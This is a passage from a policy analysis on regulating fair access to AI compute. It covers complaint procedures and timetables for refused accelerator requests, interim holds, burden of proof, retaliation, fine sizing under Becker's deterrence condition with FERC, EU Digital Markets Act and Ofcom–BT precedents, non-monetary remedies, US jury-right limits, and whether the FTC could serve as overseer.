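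Section 208 of the Communications Act lets any person complain to the FCC about a telephone company or other carrier. The FCC may not dismiss a complaint merely because the complainant suffered no direct damage. The same rule for compute access would help a lab that found accelerators elsewhere at the last minute but still wanted a ruling. Congress gave the FCC 90 days to act on complaints that a company like Bell Atlantic, after winning permission to sell long-distance calls, had stopped meeting the conditions. A 90-day limit is much better than none, but it suits a continuing business relationship more than a single training run.

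The Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 2022 created a procedure for **shipping charge complaints**. A shipper sends the Federal Maritime Commission its invoices and other details, and the commission must investigate. If the dispute is over demurrage or detention, which are fees for keeping containers too long, the carrier has to prove that the charge was reasonable. This helps customers who cannot see the carrier's records. But the procedure only covers charges a carrier has already imposed, so an exporter whose cargo was never loaded must use a different procedure. A similar system for compute would work well for overbilling complaints, but poorly for complaints that the lab refused to provide access.

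**Article 10 of the EU Data Act**, as adopted in 2023, mostly concerns disputes over access to data, but it also gives customers and providers of data-processing services, such as cloud computing, access to certified dispute settlement bodies. Their disputes must concern Articles 23 to 31, which deal with switching providers and using several at once. A lab could therefore use this route if it could not move its data out, but not if it could not get accelerators. The decision binds only parties that agreed to it in advance, so a provider that expects to lose can decline.

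The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains a form of final-offer arbitration. Each side proposes payment terms, and the Competition and Markets Authority must choose one proposal without changing it. If a fair price for the lab's cluster is about $2.70 an accelerator-hour, and the provider proposes $3.60 and the lab $2.50, the authority will probably choose the lab's offer because it is closer to the fair price. An arbitrator who could split the difference would set $3.05, which rewards the provider for starting high. Under final-offer arbitration, both sides have a reason to propose realistic terms because neither can count on a compromise.

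The British process is a last resort that the authority can use only against a company that it has designated as having strategic market status, and only after that company has breached an order about fair and reasonable terms. The process settles what the customer pays, so it would work well if the provider had offered the 8,000 accelerators at an absurd price. But choosing between two prices cannot establish whether the block of accelerators existed.

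A legislature also has to decide who can file a complaint. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites press reports that Anthropic curtailed the use of its models by xAI, a competitor that reached them through the coding tool Cursor. A procedure open only to direct customers would have excluded xAI, which was Cursor's customer. It would also exclude developers that rent compute through resellers. FERC's "any person" rule avoids this problem.

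### A timetable that could save the start date

None of these routes is quick enough for the lab, but a procedure designed for compute disputes could be. The provider already has the log, and the overseer's staff can already read it, so nobody would have to spend months requesting documents.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider refuses and gives a reason |
| 1 to 6 | A manager from outside the sales team and the AI lab reviews the refusal |
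| 8 | The lab files a short complaint, and the provider must not promise the block to anyone for dates after day 59 |
| 11 | The provider answers and sends the referee its records for day 0 |
| 22 | The referee rules |
| 32 | The overseer finishes any review of the ruling |
| 46 | Last day on which an order could save the start date |

Internal review comes first because some refusals will be mistakes. A salesperson may have searched one building instead of the whole region, and a colleague could correct that within an hour. FERC asks complainants whether they tried its hotline or another informal method, but accepts an explanation if they did not. A compute rule should be equally flexible, and let the customer go to the overseer if the provider hasn't replied within five days. Otherwise a provider could use its own review to delay the complaint.

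The referee should be an engineer who knows how clusters work, with a lawyer available to help. British construction law has used a similar system since the 1990s. When a builder and a client disagree, either can take the dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The parties must obey the decision at once, although a court or arbitrator can later reach a different one. If the lab filed on day 8, 28 days would be quick enough. By contrast, the FCC's accelerated docket, created in 1998 for suitable telephone disputes, had a target of 60 days, which would mean a decision for this lab by day 68.

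An engineer could narrow the dispute quickly. Suppose the provider says that it moved its reserve of 5,000 spares into the large block on the morning of day 0, and that the booking system had been right the day before the refusal. The move left 3,000 accelerators. The referee checks the repair records and finds that the network has never needed more than 900 spares at once. On those figures, the provider could not safely have supplied all 8,000 but could have supplied about 7,100. The referee can order it to offer that many and ask why it moved the spares that morning. If the answer involves the affiliate, the case should go to the overseer's auditors, who have more time.

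### Holding the block until the ruling

If the provider signs a three-year contract for the accelerators with someone else on day 10, a ruling in the lab's favour on day 22 will be much less useful. The least burdensome temporary order is a hold, which bars the provider from committing the accelerators past day 59. The lab does not need them until day 60, so the provider can keep renting them out until then and loses only the chance to sign a long contract during the two-week wait.

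A hold costs more when the customer wanted the accelerators immediately. Keeping 8,000 of them idle for 14 days, at $3 an hour, costs about $8.1 million in rent. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge, wrote the general test for temporary orders as a formula in 1986. With slightly different letters, a judge should grant the order if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

An order is justified when p is more than C / (H + C), where p is the chance that the complainant is right, H is the harm it will suffer if it is right and gets no order, and C is the harm the order will do if the complainant is wrong. If the customer stands to lose $30 million and C is $8.1 million, the threshold is about 21%. If the provider can fill the block with interruptible work at half the usual rent, C falls to about $4 million and the threshold to about 12%.

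The numbers are much harder to estimate in a real dispute. Both sides will exaggerate their losses, and C should include the harm to any other customer who was next in line. Still, the formula shows why an overseer should not wait until it is sure, since a temporary order can be right even when the complainant will probably lose.

An order to supply the cluster before the ruling is a bigger step. Once a training run is under way, taking back its accelerators wastes time and money, even if the lab can save its progress and resume elsewhere. The overseer should reserve such orders for cases where the start date comes before any possible ruling and the evidence is strong. Britain's digital markets law has a comparable threshold for interim orders. The authority must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and consider the order necessary as a matter of urgency, for example to prevent significant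 damage to someone.

### Who has to prove what

Normally a complainant must prove its case, but the lab would then have to prove what happened inside a building it has never entered. A fairer rule would shift part of the burden to the provider once the lab shows that the provider had listed enough capacity as available. The provider would then have to explain the refusal with records from that day, and would lose if it produced none.

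The Federal Maritime Commission's 2024 rule on refusals of vessel space broadly requires a shipper to present enough evidence to suggest a violation, after which the carrier has to justify its conduct. The shipper keeps the final burden of persuading the commission, so the carrier wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. The charge complaint process from 2022 goes further by requiring the carrier to prove that certain fees were reasonable.

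The milder version is better for refusals of compute. An honest provider can easily meet it, since it only has to produce records that the law already requires. If a provider also lost every case in which the evidence was evenly balanced, it might give scarce accelerators to the customers who seemed most likely to complain.

Even under the milder version, a provider can protect itself by posting less capacity if only posted capacity shifts the burden. The burden should therefore also shift when an affiliate receives a comparable block within, say, 30 days of the refusal, or when the overseer finds that the posted figure was too low. The overseer should check for such transfers automatically whenever a complaint arrives, because the lab will usually have no other way to learn of them.

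### Publishing the decisions

The overseer should publish each ruling with its reasons. Ramzanali's model bill does not define "similarly situated", so neither the lab nor the provider can know in advance whether a three-year order deserves priority over a four-month one. A few published rulings would settle such questions, and providers could adjust their policies without waiting for a complaint against them.

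FERC generally treats the contents of a formal complaint as public, although complainants can ask for an exception. In a compute dispute, the overseer could publish its reasoning at once but delay the details of the largest orders, as it would in an audit report. It should also publish how many complaints it received, how long each took, and how many ended in settlement.

Settlements can hide a pattern of refusals. When a company satisfies a complaint under FERC's Rule 206, both sides sign a statement of when and how it did so and ask FERC to dismiss the case. This is sensible for an isolated mistake, but a provider could offer accelerators to every customer that complains and keep refusing those that don't, without the practice appearing in a ruling. A compute overseer should therefore be able to continue a case after the customer has withdrawn.

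### Customers who are afraid to complain

A lab that complains about a refusal may still rent 3,000 other accelerators from the same provider. The provider could answer the lab's support requests more slowly, decline to renew its discount, or stop telling it early about new chips. Each of these would be hard to connect to the complaint.

The 2022 shipping law forbids carriers to retaliate against a shipper for filing a complaint. Such a ban is necessary but does little if nobody can detect a breach. Requests for giant clusters are too few for statistical tests, but a customer may file hundreds of support requests and small on-demand orders in a year. The overseer can use the request log to compare how the provider handled these before and after the complaint, and how it treated other customers over the same months. For rarer events, such as refusing to renew a contract, the provider should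 have to justify any worse treatment in the year after the complaint.

Anonymity protects small customers better than large ones. If 500 startups failed to get eight accelerators last month, the provider won't easily guess which of them called a hotline, but if it refused one order for 8,000, it will know immediately who complained. A formal complaint under FERC's rules cannot be anonymous, because the complainant has to send the accused company a copy when filing. To shield a customer's identity, a trade association could complain on behalf of several members, or the overseer could take a confidential tip and open a case in its own name. Staff with access to the log could check a simple tip the same day.

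### Complainants that run out of time

The Windsurf case shows how quickly the facts of a dispute can change, though it concerned access to AI models rather than compute. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding startup five days' notice that it was ending its access to certain Claude models. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and some of its frustrated users left for competitors. A complaint made in early June and decided in five months would have been resolved in November, but by mid-July Google had hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and another company had agreed to buy the rest.

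The cut-off probably did not cause the sale. OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf had collapsed, partly over concerns about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. A referee would still have had useful evidence within days. Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The first statement suggests a shortage, and the second a wish not to supply a competitor. Usage records could have helped show how much each mattered.

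For compute, a hold and a quick referee are the main protections for a startup short of money. The overseer should also be able to finish the case if the startup closes on day 90, since the same provider may be refusing other customers for the same reason. Small companies also need a short complaint form. A startup with six employees cannot easily spare two of them for two weeks to prepare a complaint, and most of what FERC asks for, such as an account of the company's conduct, would already be in the compute provider's log.

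### Using complaints to jump the queue

At $3 an hour, the lab's four-month order is worth about $69 million. A complaint that costs $16,480 is trivial beside that, so if complaining improved a customer's chances even slightly, every large customer would complain after every refusal. Small customers, who can't keep lawyers on hand, would fall further behind.

The best safeguard is to give a successful complainant only the place in the queue that it would have had under fair treatment. Suppose a provider passes over a lab and two other customers to serve its own affiliate, and the lab complains. If the other two asked for the same block of compute before the lab did, the first of them should get it. The overseer would have to notify both of those customers and let them respond.

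This removes the incentive to complain just to jump the queue, but it also weakens the incentive to report real discrimination, because the lab that complains pays for a complaint that benefits someone else. The provider should therefore reimburse the complainant's reasonable costs whenever the referee finds a breach, even if another lab receives the accelerators.

Holds need a separate safeguard, because a large developer could use a hold to keep a block of compute away from a smaller competitor. A customer that requests a hold should have to pay a deposit, confirm that it will take the cluster on the stated date if it wins, and pay for the hold if the referee finds that it knowingly made a false claim. Small customers could afford the deposit if it were set as a share of the order. A customer that loses an honest dispute should pay nothing extra, because otherwise only the richest companies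 would take the risk.

A developer can also use a complaint to get information. It might care less about the 8,000 accelerators than about finding out what the provider's own lab is training. Sending the records to the referee and outside experts, and not to the complainant's staff, removes most of that benefit.

### Why complaints cannot replace audits

A customer complains only if it suspects unfair treatment and thinks a complaint is worth the trouble. Suppose a provider wrongly refuses 20 customers in a year, one in ten of them has good reason to be suspicious, and three in ten of those are willing to complain. Each wrongful refusal then has a 3% chance of producing a complaint, and the overseer has a 46% chance of receiving at least one. An audit of 40 refusals chosen at random from 400, as in the earlier example, has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. These complaint rates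 are guesses, but the combined 3% rate would have to be more than three times as high for complaints to match the audit.

A customer is also unlikely to notice gradual damage to its service. Ramzanali and Rajan warn that a supplier can throttle the service instead of cutting it off, which is harder to detect. If a cluster's network runs 10% below its proper speed, the customer may mistake this for an ordinary technical problem.

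Even public records can stay wrong for years without anyone complaining. In January 2020 a utility posted a file on OASIS that should have contained a year of data on how well the utility had balanced supply and demand, but it held only error messages. Nobody corrected it until 2025, when an employee tried to open it, and the utility then reported itself to FERC. The mistake caused no apparent harm, which may be why nobody noticed, but a routine check would have found it in minutes.

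Before Order 888 set general rules, electricity regulators relied on individual cases. A company that could not get transmission service could ask FERC to order a utility to provide it. Many deals had to be negotiated faster than FERC could issue an order, so the opportunity was often gone by the time a company won. General rules and postings helped, but in 1999 FERC concluded that its standard terms of service still could not fully remedy discrimination. Utilities still had the incentive and ability to discriminate, especially where the terms left them a lot of discretion.

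A provider's discretion over reserves, site plans and delivery dates affects every customer at once, and a ruling on one refusal may not limit that discretion. Complaints still help the overseer decide where to look. Three complaints about the same network in a quarter are a good reason to audit it early. But an absence of complaints could mean that customers are satisfied, afraid to complain, or have stopped asking, so the overseer should also pick some sites at random.

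## Setting penalties and other remedies

When an overseer proves that a provider favoured its affiliate, the remedies have to cost the provider more than it expected to earn from the breach. Otherwise the provider can treat fines as a business expense.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about profit will obey a rule if:

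p × F > G

Here G is what the company expects to gain by breaking the rule, F is the fine, and p is the chance that the overseer discovers and proves the breach.

Suppose a provider gains $200 million by withholding capacity from a rival, and the overseer catches this one time in four. The fine must exceed $800 million to make withholding unprofitable on average. If the overseer can also take back the $200 million gain, a fine of just over $600 million is enough.

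If the law caps the fine at $1.5 million a day and the provider withholds the capacity for 180 days, the most it can pay is $270 million. A fine of that size deters the provider only if the chance of detection is above about 74%. An overseer that relied on complaints would probably have a much lower chance of detecting the violation. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal had a 3% chance of producing a complaint. Even if every complaint led to a proven case, the fine would have to exceed $6.7 billion to deter the provider.

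Better detection is a substitute for larger fines. If request logs and audits raised the chance of detection from 25% to 75%, the necessary fine would fall from $800 million to about $267 million.

Very large fines also make honest providers too cautious, because overseers make mistakes. If an overseer wrongly imposed an $800 million fine after 2% of a provider's honest refusals, each honest refusal would cost the provider an average of $16 million in fines. The provider could reduce that risk by accepting customers who may not pay, holding accelerators idle so that it rarely has to choose between customers, or building less capacity for rent. The heaviest fines should be for conduct that is unlikely to be an honest mistake, such as making a false entry in the request log.

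A narrow breach may not deserve a fine. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, allowed BT to take more than 159 working days on up to 3% of its orders for business lines. BT took that long on 3.18%. Ofcom found a breach but imposed no penalty, partly because the margin was so narrow and BT's service had improved overall (Ofcom, 2017).

### Why the gain from delaying a rival is hard to value

The $200 million in the example is much harder to establish in a real case. Suppose the affiliate earns $20 billion a year, and the provider delays a rival's new model by three months. If the rival would have taken 1% of the affiliate's business during those months, the delay is worth $50 million in revenue to the affiliate. If it would have taken 10%, and the affiliate keeps that business for a full year, the delay is worth $2 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, and ignoring the cost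 of serving users, the necessary fine could be from $200 million to $8 billion.

Nobody can observe how the rival's model would have sold if it had come out on time. It might have disappointed users, or a third developer might have released something better in the same month. The rival may also have found accelerators elsewhere and lost only three weeks. If the provider owns a minority stake in the affiliate, part of its gain will be a rise in the value of that stake, but that value can change for many other reasons.

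The relevant gain for deterrence is the one the provider expected when it made the decision, and its internal forecasts are often the best evidence of that. If a planning document predicted that early access to a cluster would bring the affiliate $500 million, the overseer can start from that number even if the product later failed. But executives who know their forecasts can be used this way will be careful about what they write down.

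The overseer could instead base the fine on something it can measure, such as rent. The order for 8,000 accelerators in the earlier complaint example was worth about $69 million in rent, so a fine of four times the rent would be about $276 million. This is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but the rent may be far below what the delay was worth to the affiliate, so a multiple of rent would work better as a minimum than as the whole fine.

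### Daily fines, turnover fines and treble damages

Existing laws use different ceilings. The table applies four of them to real companies or to invented cases.

| Instrument | Ceiling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's main civil penalty | $1,584,648 per violation per day | $285 million for one violation lasting 180 days |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 10% of worldwide annual turnover | About $40 billion for Alphabet |
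| UK Communications Act, as applied to BT | 10% of turnover in the relevant business | About £1.8 billion for BT in 2017 |
| Model US cloud bill, private lawsuits | Three times the damages, plus legal costs | $90 million for a lab that proves a $30 million loss |

**Daily fines** grow with the length of the breach, which gives the company a reason to stop. FERC's figure comes from the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026). Agencies normally raise such amounts every year, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase. According to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data.

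At FERC's rate, a fine for a 180-day violation would deter a provider that gains $200 million from it only if the chance of detection were above 70%. The rate applies per violation, so how violations are counted matters as much as the rate itself. A provider that exaggerated its reserve and used the inflated figure to refuse five customers for those 180 days would face a maximum fine of $285 million if this counted as one violation and $1.4 billion if it counted as five. A compute law should specify that each wrongly refused request counts as a separate violation.

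Actual payments can be far below the maximum penalty. Stronghold, the company that held back electricity to mine cryptocurrency, agreed to pay about $1.4 million in penalties and returned profits, less than FERC's maximum penalty for one violation on one day.

**Turnover fines** grow with the size of the company. A $285 million fine is about 0.07% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, which Startmag's *Why the EU fined Google 890 million euros* (2026) reports as $402.8 billion. Under the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms, the European Commission could in principle fine Alphabet $40 billion.

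The Commission has used very little of this range. It fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Together these fines come to roughly $1 billion, or a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's revenue. The only other fines under the Digital Markets Act are €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026).

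The European Commission based Google's fines on the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breaches. It did not publish an estimate of Google's gains or of the chance that the breaches would go undetected, so the announcement does not show whether the fines meet Becker's condition. The case also took 28 months, from March 2024 to July 2026, and a developer short of accelerators might have missed several generations of models in that time. But Google had begun testing changes to its search results before the decision, and the Commission described some of them as substantial progress, so the investigation and the threat of a larger fine may have achieved more than the fines themselves.

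If Google does not comply within 60 days, the Commission can add further daily penalties of up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily turnover, or about $55 million a day. A daily penalty would suit a compute provider that ignores an order to supply a customer, because the provider is unlikely to gain that much from another day's delay.

None of this yet applies to the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. In June 2026 the Commission told both companies that it provisionally considered them subject to the law, and The Business Times expected a final decision in November. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026) cites unnamed sources who expected the decision within a few weeks, and suggests that news could come as soon as the new year. The companies would then have six months to comply. Even then, the rule that Google broke may not cover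 decisions about who gets scarce accelerators, because it is about how a platform ranks its own services.

**Treble damages** reward customers for finding and proving breaches. Under section 301(b) of Ramzanali's model bill, anyone injured by a breach could sue in federal court for three times the loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The court could add interest on the actual loss, for example if the provider had deliberately delayed the case. Companies controlled by a foreign adversary could not sue. The bill also provides for civil penalties payable to the government but leaves the amount blank.

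If the customer's loss equals the provider's gain, treble damages deter the provider when more than one in three wronged customers sue and win. For compute, the two amounts may differ greatly. A lab that proves a $30 million loss receives $90 million, less than half of the $200 million the provider gained in the example. The lab would also have to show a court how much it would have profited from a product it never released. If three customers wanted the same block of accelerators, the provider can argue that at least two of them would have gone without it anyway.

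Lawsuits are therefore a useful addition to fines but a weak replacement for them. They are most likely to work against price discrimination, because the customer can calculate its loss from invoices.

### Automatic payments in New York

Regulators can avoid arguing over each failure by setting the payments in advance. When Bell Atlantic won permission to sell long-distance calls in New York, the state's plan made the company credit its rivals' bills if it missed targets for the service it gave them. The FCC calculated that the company had up to $269 million a year at risk, about 36% of what it earned from local service in the state after costs. By 2006 the plan also barred the company, by then called Verizon, from recovering revenue lost through the credits.

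The amounts were large, but they did not prevent the wave of lost orders that the official measures missed, so regulators had to negotiate new measures and new payments.

In the settlement of March 2000, the FCC required Bell Atlantic to pay $3 million at once and to average at least 90% across three new weekly measures. Two consecutive weeks below 90% would cost $4 million, a third week another $8 million and a fourth another $12 million. Instead of making any of these payments, the company could stop signing up long-distance customers until its score had recovered for two weeks. One of the measures counted time from when a rival reported a missing notice, so Bell Atlantic could no longer improve its score by failing to record an order.

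Commissioner Gloria Tristani dissented. She wanted Bell Atlantic to show why the FCC should not suspend its right to sell long-distance service to new customers, because evidence suggested that the company had treated rivals worse after it got that right.

The FCC later reported substantial improvements and ended the arrangement, and New York added the new standards to its own plan. Bell Atlantic also agreed to give its wholesale customers credits for the failures. The payments may not have contributed much to the recovery, because Bell Atlantic had already changed its hardware, software and procedures in February and early March. Early reports suggested that these changes were working before the first penalty week could begin.

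Automatic payments would suit late deliveries of compute. A provider that promises 8,000 accelerators on 1 June could owe three days' rent for each day it is late, or about $1.7 million a day at $3 per accelerator-hour. These payments would not help a customer the provider refused outright. They would also encourage providers to promise later dates, so the overseer would still need to compare the dates offered to affiliates and rivals.

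### How exceptions became a loophole at BT

BT's competitors depended on its network for Ethernet lines, which are dedicated connections for businesses and mobile networks. BT's contract promised delivery within 30 working days. After that, BT owed the customer a month's rent for every day of delay, up to 60 days. It was supposed to deduct the payments automatically from the customer's next bill.

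The contract had a reasonable exception called Deemed Consent, which BT describes as an agreed process for rescheduling an installation in specific circumstances beyond its control. If a landowner were slow to let engineers onto a site, for example, BT could treat the customer as having agreed to a later date and would owe nothing until that date passed.

The exception was worth a lot of money to BT. If a line rents for £500 a month and arrives 60 days late, BT owes the customer £30,000. If BT uses the exception to extend the deadline by 55 days, it owes £2,500.

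Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision under Section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) describes how BT used this exception from January 2013 to December 2014. Facing large compensation bills, BT systematically moved deadlines after the event, including on orders it had already completed. Ofcom found evidence that senior managers at Openreach did this deliberately and with the knowledge of its executive team. BT also failed to tell customers properly when it used the exception.

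Customers could appeal, but on 161 orders BT lost the appeal and still underpaid, by a total of £719,000. This was partly because its software did not let staff move a deadline back. The affected customers seem not to have noticed, most likely because BT calculated the payments itself. The problem came to light only through Ofcom's investigation, which followed a complaint by Vodafone about Deemed Consent.

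Ofcom cut BT's fine by 30%, from £60 million to £42 million, because BT admitted liability and settled. BT also had to repay its customers within a year, and any customer who doubted the calculation could have an independent auditor check it for free. According to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Fines BT £42m For Breaching Ethernet Contract Commitments*, BT set aside £300 million for this.

Ofcom wanted the fine to be large enough that breaking the law would not be more profitable than complying. By Becker's condition, it may not have been. If BT had saved £300 million, and being caught cost it that amount plus the £42 million fine, breaking the law would have been unprofitable only if the chance of detection were above 88%. The true saving was probably smaller, because ISPreview (2017) reports that the compensation ran until September 2016, well beyond the period of the main breach. But even with a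 saving of £100 million, the threshold would be about 70%. Repayment returns customers' money and removes the company's gain, but only the amount charged on top of it offsets the chance that a breach goes undetected.

Bell Atlantic's settlement also had exceptions for strikes, natural disasters, unreasonable conduct by rivals and other causes beyond its control. To use one, the company had to ask the FCC to agree that no payment was due, whereas BT applied its exception itself and customers normally had five days to object.

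A compute rule should require the provider to pay first and claim the money back from the overseer afterwards. It should allow an exception only if the provider recorded it, with evidence, before the original deadline. For example, a burst cooling pipe on 20 May could excuse a late delivery on 1 June, but not if the provider first recorded it in July.

### Remedies other than money

An **order to supply** gives the customer a cluster, which a fine does not. It is the natural remedy when the overseer has proved that a particular refusal was unfair and suitable accelerators are free or soon will be. If the original block is gone, the overseer can order the provider to offer the next comparable one at the original price. During a shortage, this will usually delay another customer, who may have done nothing wrong. The model bill would also let customers ask a court directly for such orders, provided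 they post a bond to cover the harm if the court later finds that it should not have granted one.

If a provider repeatedly favours its affiliate but always has a plausible reason, the overseer can **reserve capacity for outsiders**. For example, it might require the provider to offer 20% of the accelerators in each new region to unaffiliated customers first. This avoids arguments about individual refusals, but it can discourage investment. Suppose a provider plans 100,000 accelerators and expects each to earn $4 an hour in its own products but only $1 an hour as a rental. Reserving 20,000 of them would cost it about $526 million a year, or 15% of its expected profit from the project, so it might build less or build elsewhere. A reservation could also leave accelerators idle when demand is low, so any that outsiders do not take within a month should become available to everyone.

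An **appointed monitor** suits a provider whose decisions depend on judgments that outsiders cannot easily check, such as the size of its reserve. The monitor's fees are small compared with the cost of a data centre, but waiting for approval could slow urgent decisions. The monitor should have direct access to the inventory, unlike the coordinator at Entergy. The appointment should end once the provider has shown lasting improvement. Bell Atlantic's obligations under its settlement would end after four weeks at an average of 95%, or twelve weeks at 90% on every new measure, with extra conditions in both cases. A provider with a few giant contracts a year would need to be assessed over years.

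**Staff separation**, as at US electric utilities, is appropriate when the affiliated AI lab learns about free capacity or rivals' plans before anyone else. Nobody could work for both the lab and the team that allocates accelerators. This would make some useful cooperation harder, such as designing chips with the developers who will use them, and senior executives would still profit when the lab does well.

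**Divestiture**, or forcing the company to sell one of the businesses, removes most of that incentive. Section 101 of Ramzanali's model bill would require it of every covered provider, whether or not the provider had broken any rule. Starting twelve months after the law took effect, no provider could own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops or sells AI models, AI applications or online software. Providers could still use AI to improve their own operations. The bill defines a beneficial interest as access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategy, so a small, passive investment might be allowed.

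A sale is very hard to reverse, and a 12-month deadline would weaken the seller's bargaining position. Providers' investments in developers have also funded a good deal of AI development, and those developers would have to find the money elsewhere. A separated lab might still get favourable treatment through a long contract signed before the sale. As a remedy for a breach, divestiture makes most sense when a provider has kept favouring its affiliate despite fines and a monitor. The Digital Markets Act similarly reserves break-ups for systematic offenders, generally companies with at least three decisions against them in eight years.

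### How jury rights limit US agencies

In the United States, the Constitution limits how an agency can collect a fine. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil cases of the kind that English courts of law traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud through its in-house judges, mainly because a civil penalty is meant to punish, which is traditionally the work of courts of law.

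A penalty for breaching a compute-access obligation would also be a punishment. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to decide some cases about modern regulatory standards that had no equivalent in the old courts. The agency could argue that the compute-access duty is such a standard, but the argument looks weak because courts were awarding damages against innkeepers and carriers that unfairly turned customers away long before regulatory agencies existed.

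In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided 8–1 on 4 June 2026, the Court clarified what agencies may still do (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026). In 2024 the FCC had ordered four mobile companies to pay a total of about $196 million for mishandling customers' location data. The companies paid, then argued in court that the FCC had denied them a jury.

The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure because the agency's penalty orders are not binding, so a company can refuse to pay. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and a jury decides the case without deferring to the FCC's findings. Until the government wins, the company owes no interest or late fee, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. As Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains, an agency can therefore determine liability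 and assess a penalty without a jury, as long as the duty to pay begins only after a jury has decided the case afresh.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he wanted the companies to get their money back. They had paid because they believed the orders were compulsory.

Companies now know they can refuse to pay, and the Congressional Research Service expects more of them may do so. The resulting delay would weaken every fine a compute overseer imposed. If a provider can earn 10% a year on its money, an $800 million fine paid five years later costs it only about $497 million in today's terms. Charging interest from the date of the order would solve this, but the Court cited the lack of interest, among other features, when it found the FCC's orders non-binding. A law that added interest would risk another challenge, so Congress might do better to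 set a higher maximum fine.

Congress could also let the overseer sue in its own name, as the model bill does, so that it would not have to wait for the Justice Department to take up the case. Alternatively, Congress could let the provider choose between a quick agency decision and a jury trial. The ruling appears to support this approach, though the Court did not decide that question.

Orders that require a provider to supply compute or accept a monitor should cause fewer problems, because courts have traditionally granted such orders without a jury. Settlements can also reduce the delay. In its 2000 settlement, Bell Atlantic gave up any statutory right to a fresh trial if the FCC had to sue to enforce the terms. A provider is unlikely to agree to that unless it expects to do worse in court.

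## Choosing the agency

Somebody has to read the logs, order the audits, rule on complaints and take providers to court. No US agency has that job today, and every existing agency that might take it lacks something important. Six things matter most in choosing one:

- **Legal authority** over cloud providers, written clearly enough to survive a lawsuit.
- **Power to compel data**, ideally as a continuous feed, since a box of documents every few years is too little.
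- **Technical staff** who can read an inventory of accelerators and tell a real network fault from an excuse.
- **Speed**, because a developer waiting for a cluster may need a ruling within weeks.
- **Independence** from the providers, and from politicians who would like compute to go to particular developers.
- **Protection of secrets**, since the logs reveal what developers plan to train and when.

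### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC is the best existing candidate in the United States, mainly because it can already demand information from almost any company. It can issue an information order, which requires a company to answer questions even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. The FTC used these orders in its study of cloud partnerships. When it is investigating a possible violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena.

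The FTC Act lets the agency ask for annual reports as well as one-off answers, so it could order providers to file their request logs. US agencies generally need approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions, but an order to the three largest providers would fall below that number.

In October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each was 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands concern possible harm to consumers, not access to compute, but they show that the FTC will use its compulsory powers on leading AI developers.

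The FTC's investigation of Microsoft is a closer precedent. The agency opened it in November 2024 and soon asked for data going back to 2016, including the cost of training models and the company's difficulties with data-centre capacity. About a third of the questions were about AI, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The FTC may therefore already hold some records of how Microsoft coped with a shortage. But the investigation has moved too slowly to have helped a startup that needed a cluster in 60 days. In February 2026, 15 months after opening it, the agency was still gathering evidence and had just sent questions to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Sophia's *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*.

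The FTC has some technical staff in its Office of Technology, through which it published its partnerships study (FTC, 2025). Most of its employees are lawyers and economists, though, so it would have to hire engineers who have run large clusters. It is better equipped to protect confidential information, because the FTC Act forbids it to publish trade secrets and an employee who leaks information can go to prison for up to a year.

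### The common-carrier exemption

A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or telephone company, that must serve the public on equal terms. The FTC Act exempts common carriers "subject to the Acts to regulate commerce", and the exemption also covers information orders. Since a compute-access obligation closely resembles a common carrier's duty, a provider might argue that the obligation itself exempts it from the FTC's authority.

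That argument would probably fail if Congress passed a separate cloud law. The "Acts to regulate commerce" are particular statutes, mainly the Communications Act and the old railway law, and a new law would not be one of them. But the FTC could lose authority over the whole cloud business if Congress wrote the duty into the Communications Act, or if the FCC classified cloud computing as a carrier service under that Act.

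If a company's cloud business were treated as a common carrier, the FTC would probably keep its authority over the rest of the company. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the common-carrier exemption from FTC authority covers only a company's common-carrier activities. Amazon's shop, for example, would stay under the FTC even if its cloud did not. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Washington and California, where the three largest cloud providers have their headquarters, but a court elsewhere could disagree.

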